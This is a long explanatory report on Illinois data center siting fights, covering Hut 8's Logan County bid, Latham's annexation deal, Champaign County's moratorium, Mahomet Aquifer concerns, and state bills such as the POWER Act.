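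In practice, a refusal is riskier. Several of the La Salle factors concern what the restriction costs the landowner, which a landowner or developer can state in dollars, while neighbors usually have only a fear of future harm. A developer can also afford appraisers, engineers and a long trial. With detailed evidence of its losses, its suit would probably be harder to dismiss before trial than the Waverly residents' suit was.

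Sangamon County's board took that risk in the spring, when it refused a solar farm after its attorney warned that the developer would have a very strong case, according to Rewind 93.5, a Springfield radio station. That warning doesn't apply to data centers, because Illinois has sharply limited counties' power to refuse solar farms specifically.

A county that refused a data center and lost in court could be worse off than one that had approved it with conditions. In La Salle, the court declared Cook County's zoning void as applied to the owner's land. After a ruling like that, a developer would have little reason to agree to the limits on water and noise that it might have accepted to get the board's vote.

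## What did Hut 8 do next, and can a developer bypass a county?

A developer in Illinois can bypass a county's zoning if a nearby city or village agrees to annex the land. Hut 8 tried this in July 2026 with Latham, a village of 350 people, while its applications to Logan County were still pending. The plan stalled within days of becoming public because the village president couldn't get enough votes. As of early December, no vote on the project had been reported in either government.

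### Two requests to the county

In late June, Hut 8 filed applications that would let the county board either rezone the site to industrial or allow the data center as a conditional use on farmland. The company argued for rezoning by saying that farm zoning "imposes a financial hardship on the property owner", according to Illinois Times' *Data center moratorium declared invalid* (2026).

Illinois Times reported that the owners belong to a family that once lived in the area but has left the state, and that Hut 8 planned to buy their land only if the county rezoned it. The hardship is therefore mostly the loss of a sale.

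In its conditional use request, Hut 8 offered large setbacks, landscaping and compliance with performance standards, all of which the county could have written into a permit. But the board had rejected the ordinance that would have made data centers a conditional use on farmland, so the county might have had no legal basis for granting the request.

Hut 8 also couldn't count on a majority of the board. Six of the eleven sitting members had supported the twelve-month moratorium and then opposed the ordinance, though some of them might still have approved a single project with strict conditions. If enough adjoining landowners had filed a written protest, a rezoning would have needed nine votes.

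By July 6, the board was considering new data center ordinances, and there was talk of letting voters have a say, according to WAND-TV's *Logan County leaders revisit data center rules*. New rules could probably have applied to Hut 8 even though it had already filed.

### The error in the applications

The Regional Planning Commission was due to vote on Hut 8's application on August 5, followed by the ZBA on August 6 and the county board on August 18. But by July 22, State's Attorney Bradley Hauge and Hut 8's lawyers were arguing about whether a technical error required the company to file again, Springfield Business Journal reported.

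Hauge's view prevailed, at least for August. On July 31 the county cancelled the ZBA meeting, and zoning officer Allan Green said mistakes in the applications had disqualified them. Hut 8 disagreed, according to Illinois Times, but could correct the mistakes and resubmit for a vote in September at the earliest. Green did not predict whether that would happen.

Nobody has said publicly what the mistakes were. Green had deemed the same applications complete on June 29, so the mistakes must have been easy to miss or open to dispute. Hut 8 could have appealed to the ZBA, but filing corrected forms would probably have been quicker.

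The county lost its moratorium because of Hauge's advice in June, but regained some of the lost time through his advice in July. The board could have used August and September to send a new moratorium through the ZBA or to pass an ordinance before Hut 8's applications returned, but no report has emerged that it did either.

### What Hut 8 offered Latham

The Latham plan consisted of an annexation agreement, business zoning that would allow a large data center, and a "community benefit agreement". Under the benefit agreement, Hut 8 would pay the village $8 million to $11 million a year for 15 years once the data center was operating. Latham's total revenue is $291,000 a year.

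The payments would equal $23,000 to $31,000 a year for each resident. They would make up about 97 percent of the village's income, so Latham would find it very hard to close the data center or even fine it heavily. Over 15 years, Hut 8 would pay $120 million to $165 million.

Village President Theodore Allen had opposed the project in December, when he thought Latham would gain nothing from it. But he told Springfield Business Journal, "It's coming, one way or the other," and he now hoped to improve the water system and the parks and to replace residents' septic tanks with a sewer system.

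If Allen was right about that, the deal made sense for Latham. Its residents would hear any noise regardless of who approved the project, and under the county's plan most of the tax money would go elsewhere. But given the votes on the county board, the data center was far from certain to come, and it might not have come without Latham's approval.

Gregory Irwin, the Hut 8 executive who had dealt with the county board, said the new arrangement would connect the project's benefits more directly with the nearest village. He said other local governments, including the county and the Mount Pulaski school district, would still receive their property taxes, and the company's financial commitments to the county would not change.

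However, if Latham approved the project, the county could not use a county permit to hold Hut 8 to its $65 million tax guarantee, so it would need a separate contract.

### The objections

Opponents argued that Latham was even less able than the county to supervise Hut 8. The village has a handful of employees and almost no businesses. Irwin answered that village officials would have "direct, hands-on oversight". Latham could afford inspectors once the payments began, but that would be after construction, when many of the most important inspections would be over.

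Hut 8's lawyers had also drafted the documents, including the zoning ordinance that would govern the project. James Jankowicz, the village attorney, was still reviewing them less than two weeks before the planned vote. Residents who wanted to read the final versions would have to file a public records request.

The founder of Logan County Indivisible, who lives across the county in Atlanta, called the plan "vile" because it cut out everyone else. About 28,000 people elect the Logan County Board, compared with 350 for Latham's village board. The families in the farmhouses closest to the site may have had the best reason to complain, because they live outside the village and can't vote for its trustees.

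Amanda Maxheimer of Sustain Logan County Communities said the plan seemed like "a lot of risk for the village of Latham." Her group's allies arranged a town hall at the Latham fire station for July 29, five days before the village board's scheduled hearing and vote.

### The missing votes

Allen at first thought three of the other four village board members liked Hut 8's plans. By July 23 he had polled them informally and concluded the plan would fail. One trustee, Ryan Virden, said residents' concerns about noise and light had confirmed his opposition, regardless of what the money might do for the village. "People move out to the rural areas for peace and quiet," he told Illinois Times.

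Illinois requires two-thirds of a village board, including the president, to approve an annexation agreement. In Latham that means four of five votes, so Virden and one other trustee could have stopped the plan.

Allen said Hut 8 had agreed by phone to withdraw its application and concentrate on the county. But on the evening of July 28, Jankowicz wrote that the August 3 meeting had been postponed and that the application "has not been withdrawn". Hut 8 wouldn't comment. It may not yet have put the withdrawal in writing, or it may have decided to keep the option open after its trouble with the county applications.

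### How annexation works

Illinois gives every city and village the power to annex land, with or without home rule. The state's Municipal Code sets out several methods. The simplest, and the one that best fits the Latham plan, works like this:

1. The land must be outside any other city or village and must adjoin the one that wants to annex it. A railroad or a river in between usually doesn't matter, but a mile of farmland does.
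2. All the owners of the land sign a petition. If any registered voters live there, at least 51 percent of them must sign too.
3. The village board votes. A majority of its members is enough for the annexation itself.
4. The village records the ordinance and a map with the county. Its own zoning then applies, and the county's no longer does.

The county board has no vote at any of these steps, and neither do people who live nearby but outside the land in question.

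Hut 8's site failed the first test because farmland separates it from Latham. Jankowicz said the annexation wouldn't take effect unless the owners of that farmland petitioned to bring it into the village. The village could then annex one parcel after another until its boundary reached the site.

This might have required only a few signatures. Farm parcels in central Illinois are often half a mile across, so land from two or three owners could fill a one-mile gap. Hut 8 could have offered to pay them or bought the land itself. But any owner could have refused, and the company would then have needed a way around that farm.

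Annexing a thin strip of land to connect the site to a municipality probably wouldn't have worked. Illinois courts expect annexed land to share a substantial boundary with the municipality, and they have rejected narrow corridors that a village used to reach a distant property.

Two other annexation methods don't require every owner's consent, but neither would have been much use to Hut 8. One is slower and starts with a court petition from a majority of the owners and a majority of the resident voters. The other lets a village annex land against the owners' wishes, but only up to 60 acres and only if other municipalities or similar boundaries surround it.

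### Annexation agreements

A village and a landowner can sign a contract, called an annexation agreement, long before the land adjoins the village. The agreement can last up to 20 years and settle the future zoning, the fees and the owner's contributions. It remains valid even if nobody yet knows how the village's boundary will reach the site.

The contract has to be with the owners of record. Hut 8 didn't own the land, so either the out-of-state family would have had to sign, or Hut 8 would have had to buy the property before getting any approval.

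Village zoning can reach the site before the village does. In most of Illinois, land under an annexation agreement comes under the village's ordinances as though it were already inside the boundary. The main exceptions are in and around Cook County. There is also a limited role for the county when the land is more than a mile and a half away:

| Distance from the village | Who controls zoning once the agreement is signed | Who controls zoning after annexation |
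|---|---|---|
| 1.5 miles or less | Village | Village |
| More than 1.5 miles | Village, unless two-thirds of the county board votes to keep control | Village |

The site's distance from Latham therefore matters, but news reports differ on it. Illinois Times put the site two miles west of the village on July 22 and one mile west later that month. Both could be roughly right, because a square 250-acre site is about six-tenths of a mile across. If it began a mile from Latham, it would end beyond the mile-and-a-half line. It isn't clear how a court would treat a property that crosses the line.

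If the site counted as more than a mile and a half away, the Logan County Board could have kept zoning control with eight votes. The six members who had opposed Hut 8 would have needed two more. If the site counted as closer, the board could not have stopped the transfer.

So the August 3 vote could have mattered more than Jankowicz's comment about the neighboring owners suggests. The annexation would have had to wait for those owners, but Latham might have been able to zone the site and approve the data center as soon as everyone signed the agreement.

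According to Illinois Times, the annual payments depended on Latham annexing the land after the owners of the property in between had petitioned. If one of them refused to petition, the village might have approved a data center and received nothing, unless Jankowicz changed the terms.

Without an annexation agreement, Latham couldn't zone the site. The city of Mattoon, southeast of Logan County, passed a data center moratorium in September that also covers land up to 1.5 miles outside its limits, according to the city's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). But Illinois cities and villages can zone beyond their boundaries in this way only where the county has no zoning of its own, and Logan County has zoning.

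Opponents can still challenge an annexation in court. In the usual lawsuit, called quo warranto, a public body must show that it had the authority to act. The state's attorney or the attorney general normally brings the suit, so Hauge could have challenged Latham if the boundary didn't touch the site. If both officials decline, residents with a direct interest can ask a judge for permission to sue, generally within one year.

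### Logan County after July

Board member J. Lance Conahan proposed putting a question on the November 2026 ballot. An Illinois county board must approve such a question at least 79 days before the election, which meant by mid-August. The board's regular meeting on August 18 fell just after the deadline, so the board would have had to act in July or call a special meeting.

No data center question seems to have reached the ballot. The result would have been only advisory, because the county board makes the zoning decision, but a lopsided vote would have been hard for members to ignore.

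Voters could also change the board. Allison Isely, a Lincoln resident who spoke against the data center in April, was collecting signatures in the spring to run as an independent for a District 5 seat, according to Illinois Times. The board was entirely Republican, but its members had split almost evenly on this issue, so a change in one or two seats could have decided Hut 8's applications either way.

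The winners of the November 3 election take office on December 7, the first Monday of December. A new board would hold any vote on Hut 8 after that date.

Hut 8 did not seem to have abandoned the project by the fall. On November 6, Crawford (2026), a *Statewide* program on Illinois public radio about the appeal of data centers for struggling towns, was published with a drawing whose caption still called the site "proposed". This is weak evidence, since a caption can stay in use after a plan is dropped. In the spring, Hut 8 had called the project "in early development" and subject to local approvals, and no approval has been reported since.

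Electricity may now be a bigger obstacle than zoning. If Hut 8 lost its contract with Ameren, as Green told residents in June, it had less need to hurry after July, which would help explain its silence since then.

### Mahomet and Clean Cloud Energy

The village of Mahomet, west of the city of Champaign, faced similar pressure. Its officials were in talks with Clean Cloud Energy, an East Coast developer, by January 2026. The county's moratorium didn't apply inside the village, so the talks could continue after April.

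They ended in October. Village President Jason Tompkins announced the decision on the 5th, and village officials said residents' questions and concerns had played a "significant role" in it, Bottar reported. Trustee Bruce Colravy, who had publicly opposed the project, credited people from the surrounding area as well as from Mahomet. The village still wants more commercial development to widen its tax base, but not data centers.

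The announcement didn't change Mahomet's zoning. A later village board could reopen the talks with Clean Cloud Energy or start new ones with another company. Residents who want something more lasting would need the village to amend its ordinance.

In both Latham and Mahomet, the village could have approved a data center over the county's objections, but local opposition was the obstacle. Village trustees may be easier to persuade than county board members because they meet their neighbors more often and a few votes can settle the matter. That also makes a village attractive to a developer with a lot of money to offer.

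### What home rule would change

Some Champaign County residents wanted the county to adopt home rule so that it could ban data centers. Supporters on the county board tried to put the question on the November ballot. In August, a bipartisan group of members blocked them, saying they didn't have enough information to decide, according to Bottar.

Champaign County is closer to home rule than most Illinois counties because it already elects a county executive. Its voters chose that form of government without home rule in 2016, and another referendum could add home rule's broader powers. The county could then argue that it no longer needed a specific state law authorizing a ban. A developer could still sue, but would have to rely more on showing that the ban was unreasonable for its land.

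Home rule wouldn't have given the county control over Mahomet, though. Under the Illinois constitution, if a home rule county's ordinance conflicts with a municipality's, the municipality's prevails within its jurisdiction. A countywide ban could therefore have pushed developers toward any village willing to accept them.

State law lets even villages as small as Latham annex and zone land, so they can approve data centers without home rule. A village of a few hundred people can therefore approve a data center, while a county of more than 200,000 may lack the authority to ban them.

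### Sidney and Tolono

Two other companies asked about land that Champaign County does control. Bottar (2026) reports in *Data center companies have approached Champaign County for projects in Sidney, Tolono* that John Hall, the county's planning and zoning director, named them in October. ABEI Energy, a Spanish power producer, first contacted the county on May 7, 2025, about a site outside Tolono. Nodiac, a Denver data center developer, asked about a site outside Sidney on August 28 and September 3, 2026.

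Neither company had applied. "I don't know how serious they are," Hall said. Both sites are on unincorporated land, so the county's moratorium covers them if the data centers are large enough. Nodiac inquired more than four months after the moratorium began, which suggests that a one-year pause doesn't deter every developer. A company that expects to spend years on a project may use the time to prepare.

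The county board's October resolution stated that no company had contacted the board about a hyperscale data center. That could be true despite the inquiries, because ABEI and Nodiac spoke to Hall's department and the size of their projects isn't public.

Sidney trustee Leroy Schluter said neither he nor the village president had known about Nodiac's interest. He thought residents would oppose a data center and said the village would consider one inside its limits only if it came with "extremely massive perks."

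Hut 8's offer to Latham would surely qualify as a massive perk. The rules on annexation agreements apply in Champaign County too, so if Nodiac's site is within a mile and a half of Sidney, the village could take over its zoning by signing an agreement with the owner, and the moratorium would no longer apply. The county controls both sites for now, but it could lose that control if a village changes its mind.

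The county could reduce this risk by asking the villages to adopt matching rules or to promise not to annex land for data centers. Local governments in Illinois can make such agreements with each other, but a village would be giving up possible income and might want something in return.

### Moving across a county line

A developer that can't find a willing village can look in the next county. The first county's zoning doesn't apply there, even though the effects of pumping from the Mahomet Aquifer cross county lines. The private wells harmed by Decatur's emergency pumping were in other counties, where residents can't vote in Decatur's elections.

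A county can do little about a data center approved by its neighbor, even if the project uses water from its side of the line. Sangamon County approved CyrusOne's data center near Waverly, a small city just over the line in Morgan County, and the project will use water from Waverly's lake. Morgan County had its own moratorium, but it couldn't affect a project in Sangamon County. The lake isn't part of the Mahomet Aquifer, but a project with wells could draw groundwater from across a county line in the same way.

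Strict rules in one county could make the effect on the aquifer worse. A company could move a few miles to avoid Champaign County's proposed ban on evaporative cooling and build cooling towers supplied by its own wells. It might then take far more groundwater than the closed-loop data center that Champaign County would have allowed. Residents whose well levels dropped could still sue under the state's reasonable-use rule, which applies in every county.

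This problem is still mostly hypothetical, since no company is known to have moved a project from one county above the aquifer to another because of a moratorium. Hut 8 stayed with the same fields through two moratoriums, a rejected ordinance and the failed approach to Latham, probably because of the Ameren substation next to them.

A company at an earlier stage, such as the site scout Clean Cloud Energy, can talk to several local governments at once and choose the most welcoming. Counties could adopt the same limits on cooling and groundwater so that a developer would gain nothing by moving. McLean County's rules and Champaign County's draft are a start, but the counties wrote them separately.

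A water authority could also cross county lines. The Imperial Valley Water Authority already covers land in Mason and Tazewell counties, over the western part of the aquifer. Creating one in the east would take a referendum, and farmers who irrigate might worry about what else it would regulate.

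## Could the state override the counties or act in their place?

The state could do either, because counties without home rule get their zoning power from the Illinois General Assembly, which can shrink that power or pass its own rules on the same subject. In recent years it has overridden counties on wind and solar farms, and it has added its own protection for the Mahomet Aquifer by banning carbon storage there. By early December 2026 it had passed nothing similar for data centers.

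### Wind and solar farms

Some Illinois counties used to ban or pause wind and solar farms, or require such large distances from homes that nobody could build one. In January 2023, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that ended this by rewriting section 5-12020 of the Counties Code. These were its main terms:

- A county may regulate commercial wind and solar farms, but its rules can't be stricter than the state's.
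- It can't keep them out of farm or industrial districts, "permanently or temporarily".
- A wind turbine must stand at least 2.1 times its full height from the home of a neighbor who isn't taking part. Solar panels must be at least 150 feet away.
- The county must hold a public hearing on each application, but it has to approve any project that meets the standards.

Under these rules, a 600-foot turbine can go up 1,260 feet from a house even if the county board would prefer half a mile.

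The word "temporarily" rules out moratoriums. If Hut 8 had wanted to build a solar farm near Latham, Logan County's pause would have been illegal even with a proper hearing. The county would also have had to approve the project if it met the standards. That is why Sangamon County's attorney warned its board about refusing a solar farm last spring.

A similar law for data centers would override much of what Champaign County's task force has drafted. If the state set the minimum distance from homes at 500 feet, for example, the county couldn't require 1,000. Logan County's board worried about such a law early in the year.

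The legislature's reason for overriding counties on wind and solar applies less clearly to data centers. A 2021 state law set targets for renewable electricity, and Illinois couldn't meet them if counties kept refusing wind and solar projects. The state has encouraged data centers with tax breaks since 2019, but it has no target for how many to build.

A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, *SB4206*, would add a data center section, 5-12025, to the Counties Code. It would also let cities and villages regulate the location of data centers up to 1.5 miles beyond their zoning jurisdiction. Under that rule, Latham might have controlled at least part of Hut 8's site without annexing it or signing an agreement with its owners. There is no report that the bill passed.

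### Carbon storage under the aquifer

In August 2025, Pritzker signed a ban on storing carbon dioxide at sites that lie over or under a sole source aquifer, or pass through one. The Mahomet is the only aquifer in Illinois with that federal designation. The designation does little by itself, and the state law gave it much more force.

This law added to local protection because it could stop a carbon storage project in the next county, which Champaign County's moratorium couldn't do. The law also left Champaign County free to go further. The county extended its moratorium four months later and kept working on permanent rules, probably because part of the county lies outside the protected area.

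State Senator Chapin Rose, a Republican from Mahomet, proposed something similar for data centers in February 2026. His bill would ban them from using Mahomet Aquifer water starting in January 2027 and give existing ones until January 2028 to find another source, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB4004* (2026).

The bill as introduced may be too broad. Champaign and Urbana get their public water from the aquifer, so a data center there might need another source even for its restrooms. The university's supercomputing center could have the same problem. Another clause would stop state agencies from issuing permits for data centers to pump from the aquifer, but most landowners in Illinois don't need a permit to pump.

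An amendment proposed in the Illinois General Assembly focuses more on information. It would require a data center to submit a plan with its average and maximum daily and monthly water demand. If the site might grow, the plan would also have to include when it would need more water and how much. These figures would be more useful to a hydrogeologist than an annual total.

Rose's bill went to a Senate panel on AI and social media on February 25 and doesn't seem to have advanced since. The carbon storage ban was probably easier to pass because few people in Illinois worked in that industry, while data centers already provide a lot of construction work.

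### What the POWER Act would require

The main data center bill is the Protecting Our Water, Energy and Ratepayers (POWER) Act, introduced in February as Senate Bill 4016 and House Bill 5513. It covers "hyperscale" data centers, and its main backer is the Illinois Clean Jobs Coalition, an alliance of environmental and other groups. The coalition's announcement, *ICJC Introduces the POWER Act to Protect Ratepayers from Data Center Impacts* (2026), cited a Union of Concerned Scientists estimate that data centers will account for up to 72 percent of the growth in Illinois' electricity demand by 2030.

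The bill would require developers to plan how to power their own data centers with renewable energy and batteries that add new capacity to the grid, according to a November press release by the bill's Senate sponsor, Ram Villivalam of Chicago (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Villivalam joins advocates to call for data center regulations*). It would also stop companies from shifting their energy costs onto other customers, according to Cities 92.9, a Bloomington-Normal radio station. Hut 8 has promised to pay for its own grid upgrades, but the bill would go further and cover power supply too.

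Data centers would have to report every quarter where they get their water and how much they take, use and discharge. They would also need a plan for water shortages and a "Water Impact Permit", according to a fuller synopsis in LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The Illinois Environmental Protection Agency would issue water permits and use them to enforce efficiency standards, Lincoln Daily News' *Political will grows for data center regulations* reported in March.

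The permit would probably do more for the Mahomet Aquifer than anything a single county could pass, because it would apply inside villages and across county lines. It could also let the agency refuse a large withdrawal before a well fails, if the final law allowed refusals on that ground.

The bill would make the developer sign a community benefits agreement, which a board of residents, organizations and local officials would enforce. Hut 8 offered such agreements voluntarily, first to Logan County and then to Latham. If they had been compulsory, the county would have lost less bargaining power when it rejected its own ordinance in June.

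Developers and local governments could no longer sign non-disclosure agreements. The ban would help where officials have promised secrecy, but it wouldn't force them to name every company that contacts them. In Champaign County, John Hall withheld such names for months, though he said he had signed no agreement.

The bill seems to leave zoning decisions to counties. The official summary, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB4016* (2026), lists changes mainly to environmental, building and utility laws. A county board would still decide whether to rezone farmland or grant a special use permit, but the developer would also need the state's permission. The state would assess a project's combined effects on the surrounding community, which could give a county board evidence it couldn't afford to collect itself.

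### Why it stalled in the spring

The legislature ended its spring session around the end of May without passing the bill. Capitol News Illinois reported that there had been no formal negotiations on it.

Carol Ammons, an Urbana Democrat who chairs the House Energy and Environment Committee, wanted at least one more hearing to let lawmakers listen to other interested groups, the Daily Herald reported. Urbana depends on the Mahomet Aquifer, so Chicago legislators ignoring central Illinois doesn't fully explain the delay.

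In an April poll, 68 percent of Illinois voters supported the bill, according to Route Fifty's *Illinois is 'not quite ready' to pass data center regulations* (2026). But the Illinois Clean Jobs Coalition conducted the poll, and voters may answer differently if the question also mentions lost construction jobs.

Andrew Rehn of Prairie Rivers Network told Route Fifty that the delay mattered because projects approved in the meantime would escape the new rules. Illinois had 115 operating data centers in January and 67 more proposed. Prairie Rivers Network's *The Illinois Legislature Chooses Data Centers Over You* (2026) counted more than 4,500 megawatts of very large data centers approved in the state in 2026. That equals nine projects the size of Hut 8's.

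### The governor's pause on tax breaks

In his February budget address, Pritzker had asked for a narrower measure, a two-year moratorium on new state tax credits for data centers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pritzker to Halt Data Center Tax Perks as Power Bills Soar* (2026). He also wanted data centers to pay higher electricity rates. The legislature adopted neither proposal.

On June 5, Governor Pritzker acted alone and told the state's commerce department to stop processing new agreements under its Data Center Investment Program from July 1, according to the press release reproduced in Miller's *Pritzker unilaterally pauses data center tax break agreements* (2026). The electrical workers' union, IBEW, objected that "no governor is a king". Pritzker said data centers were "asking just too much for too little in return", Bloomberg Government reported in *Illinois Joins Ohio in Ordering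 Pause on Data Center Tax Credits* (2026).

The program's main benefit is a sales tax exemption on equipment. The state's basic rate is 6.25 percent, so a company that bought $1 billion of servers would save $62.5 million, and large data centers replace their servers every few years. Losing the exemption could make a company choose another state.

But the governor's pause doesn't stop anyone from building. A company can still apply for zoning, buy land and start work if it is willing to pay the tax. The order applies to new agreements, so it shouldn't affect the one CyrusOne signed on May 20 for its data center in Sangamon County. It also didn't change Hut 8's obstacles in Logan County, which were zoning and possibly electricity.

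This differs from a moratorium like Champaign County's. Illinois has no statewide data center moratorium. New York has one, which some legislators there consider too weak, Inside Climate News reported in early December.

### The November veto session

Illinois legislators return to Springfield each fall for a short session, officially to consider bills the governor has vetoed. In mid-October, Governor Pritzker said there was still disagreement about data centers but he expected a bill to be ready (Talamonti, 2026, *Disagreement remains over data center legislation*).

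On November 18, hundreds of environmental advocates rallied with Villivalam, and the Senate Energy and Public Utilities Committee held a hearing on his bill. Negotiations continued through Thanksgiving week but had broken down by December 2, although several people involved said talks would go on after the session (Doughterty, 2026, *Data center inaction*). Villivalam was also sponsoring a second bill, which environmental advocates called the "skinny" version.

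In *Bears get stadium bill, data centers avoid regulation*, Miller (2026) wrote that labor and environmental groups seemed at times to be farther apart than ever. He explained that energy bills in Illinois need both groups' agreement because unions supply money and workers to Democratic campaigns and environmentalists have public opinion on their side. Legislators did pass a bill, by large majorities, to help the Chicago Bears build a stadium. Kelly Cassidy, who voted against it, said she had received perhaps one email asking her to save the Bears and hundreds about other things, including food benefits and data centers' water use.

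Legislators have a last chance to pass the POWER Act in January, before the current General Assembly ends, according to *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall* (Gopal, 2026). A law passed in the fall needs a three-fifths vote in each chamber to take effect before the following June, but from January 1 a simple majority is enough. If the bill fails again, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new legislature takes office on January 13.

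Champaign County's pause expires in mid-April 2027, but the legislature's spring session normally runs until the end of May. Unless a bill passes in January, the county will probably have to finish its ordinance without knowing the state's rules, or extend its pause.

### Congress

No federal law currently seems to limit a county's choice of where to allow data centers, apart from general constitutional protections for landowners. In September, the US Senate failed to advance a bill on data centers' effect on energy bills, according to the Associated Press' *Data center bill falls short in Senate* (2026). Heatmap News' *The Permitting Bill’s Next Battleground* (2026) reported that a broader permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, had passed the Senate and was waiting for the House in late November.

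### What each side wants

Environmental groups mostly want the full POWER Act. NRDC, a national environmental organization, emphasizes the act's protection against higher household bills in *Lawmakers Fail to Pass POWER Act While Continuing Big Tech Tax Incentives*. Prairie Rivers Network is at least as concerned about water as about bills. Supporters also argue that local governments shouldn't have to face such large companies without the state's help.

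Building trades unions want the construction work, so they have reason to resist anything that could send projects to Indiana or Iowa. In Champaign County, they said they could accept reasonable standards but not long delays. The POWER Act's state permits could bring both standards and delays, so a deal might depend on how quickly the state would have to decide on permits.

Companies would have to spend more. The law firm HeplerBroom's *Illinois’ Proposed POWER Act* advises developers to plan for higher infrastructure and compliance costs and to check a site's power and water early. Some people think the problem is exaggerated. At a hearing in the spring, a speaker named Poulos said data centers had become "the boogeymen of increased power costs" (Shaw Local, *Illinois weighs new data center limits as massive projects reshape towns*, 2026). Jeff Keicher, a Republican legislator from Sycamore,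 near Meta's DeKalb data center, complained of "fear-mongering".

They have a point about prices, because a very large new customer raises demand, and it is reasonable to ask that customer to bring new supply. But Villivalam's press release went too far in blaming rising energy prices nationwide "almost entirely" on data centers. Fuel costs and repairs to old power lines matter too.

At the same hearing, a speaker named Ayers complained about noise from CyrusOne's Aurora data center, saying people nearby "don't know a moment's peace," and asked why the company was planning a bigger one in Sangamon County before fixing the first. The POWER Act's main provisions would do little about noise, so neighbors would still depend on local rules.

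Not all county officials welcome state help. ISACo, the state association of counties, opposes the POWER Act and calls it a mandate (ISACo, *HYPERSCALE DATA CENTERS*, 2026). It may be concerned that counties would get new duties without money to carry them out. ISACo also opposes Rose's bill (ISACo, *AQUIFER PROTECTION ACT*, 2026), though some of its members might disagree, since Champaign County's draft would restrict data centers' use of the same aquifer.

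### State rules or local control?

The best argument for statewide rules is that the aquifer crosses county lines. No ordinance in Champaign County could stop a data center in a neighboring county from drawing on the same water. Unless the counties agree on a single limit for the whole aquifer, only the state can set one.

County governments also have small staffs, and the mistakes in Champaign County's draft suggest that this work is hard even for a county with professional planners. It would make more sense for the state to hire a few hydrogeologists and power engineers than for dozens of counties to look for their own.

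Local control also has advantages. The aquifer varies so much from place to place that a statewide pumping limit could be too strict for one site and too loose for another, and noise depends on the distance to the nearest house. A county board can take these differences into account. Residents who dislike its decision can also protest at its next meeting, which is much easier for a farmer near Latham than protesting in Springfield.

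Counties can also move faster than the state. McLean County passed permanent rules in June. The legislature had not agreed on any by December, so a county that had left the matter to the state in February would have had no new protection.

The disagreement is partly about what kind of state law people expect. A minimum standard, like the carbon storage ban, leaves counties free to be stricter, while a maximum, like the wind and solar law, can force them to accept projects they don't want. Someone who trusts the legislature to set a minimum has little reason to oppose a state law, but developers would probably ask for some protection from local refusals in return for tougher rules on water and power.

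Environmental groups largely supported the 2023 law that took away counties' power to refuse wind and solar farms, but many of them now want communities to have a stronger voice on data centers. They can defend both positions, because wind and solar farms help meet the state's climate targets while data centers make them harder to reach. But a union leader could use almost the same argument to support limiting counties' power over data centers, based on jobs instead of climate.

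It would make sense for the state to control large groundwater withdrawals and electricity costs, whose effects cross county lines, and for counties to decide on noise, setbacks and the loss of farmland. The POWER Act comes fairly close to this division. Counties would still have reason to check the final text for limits on their zoning power, since even one sentence limiting it could matter more to them than all the rules on water.
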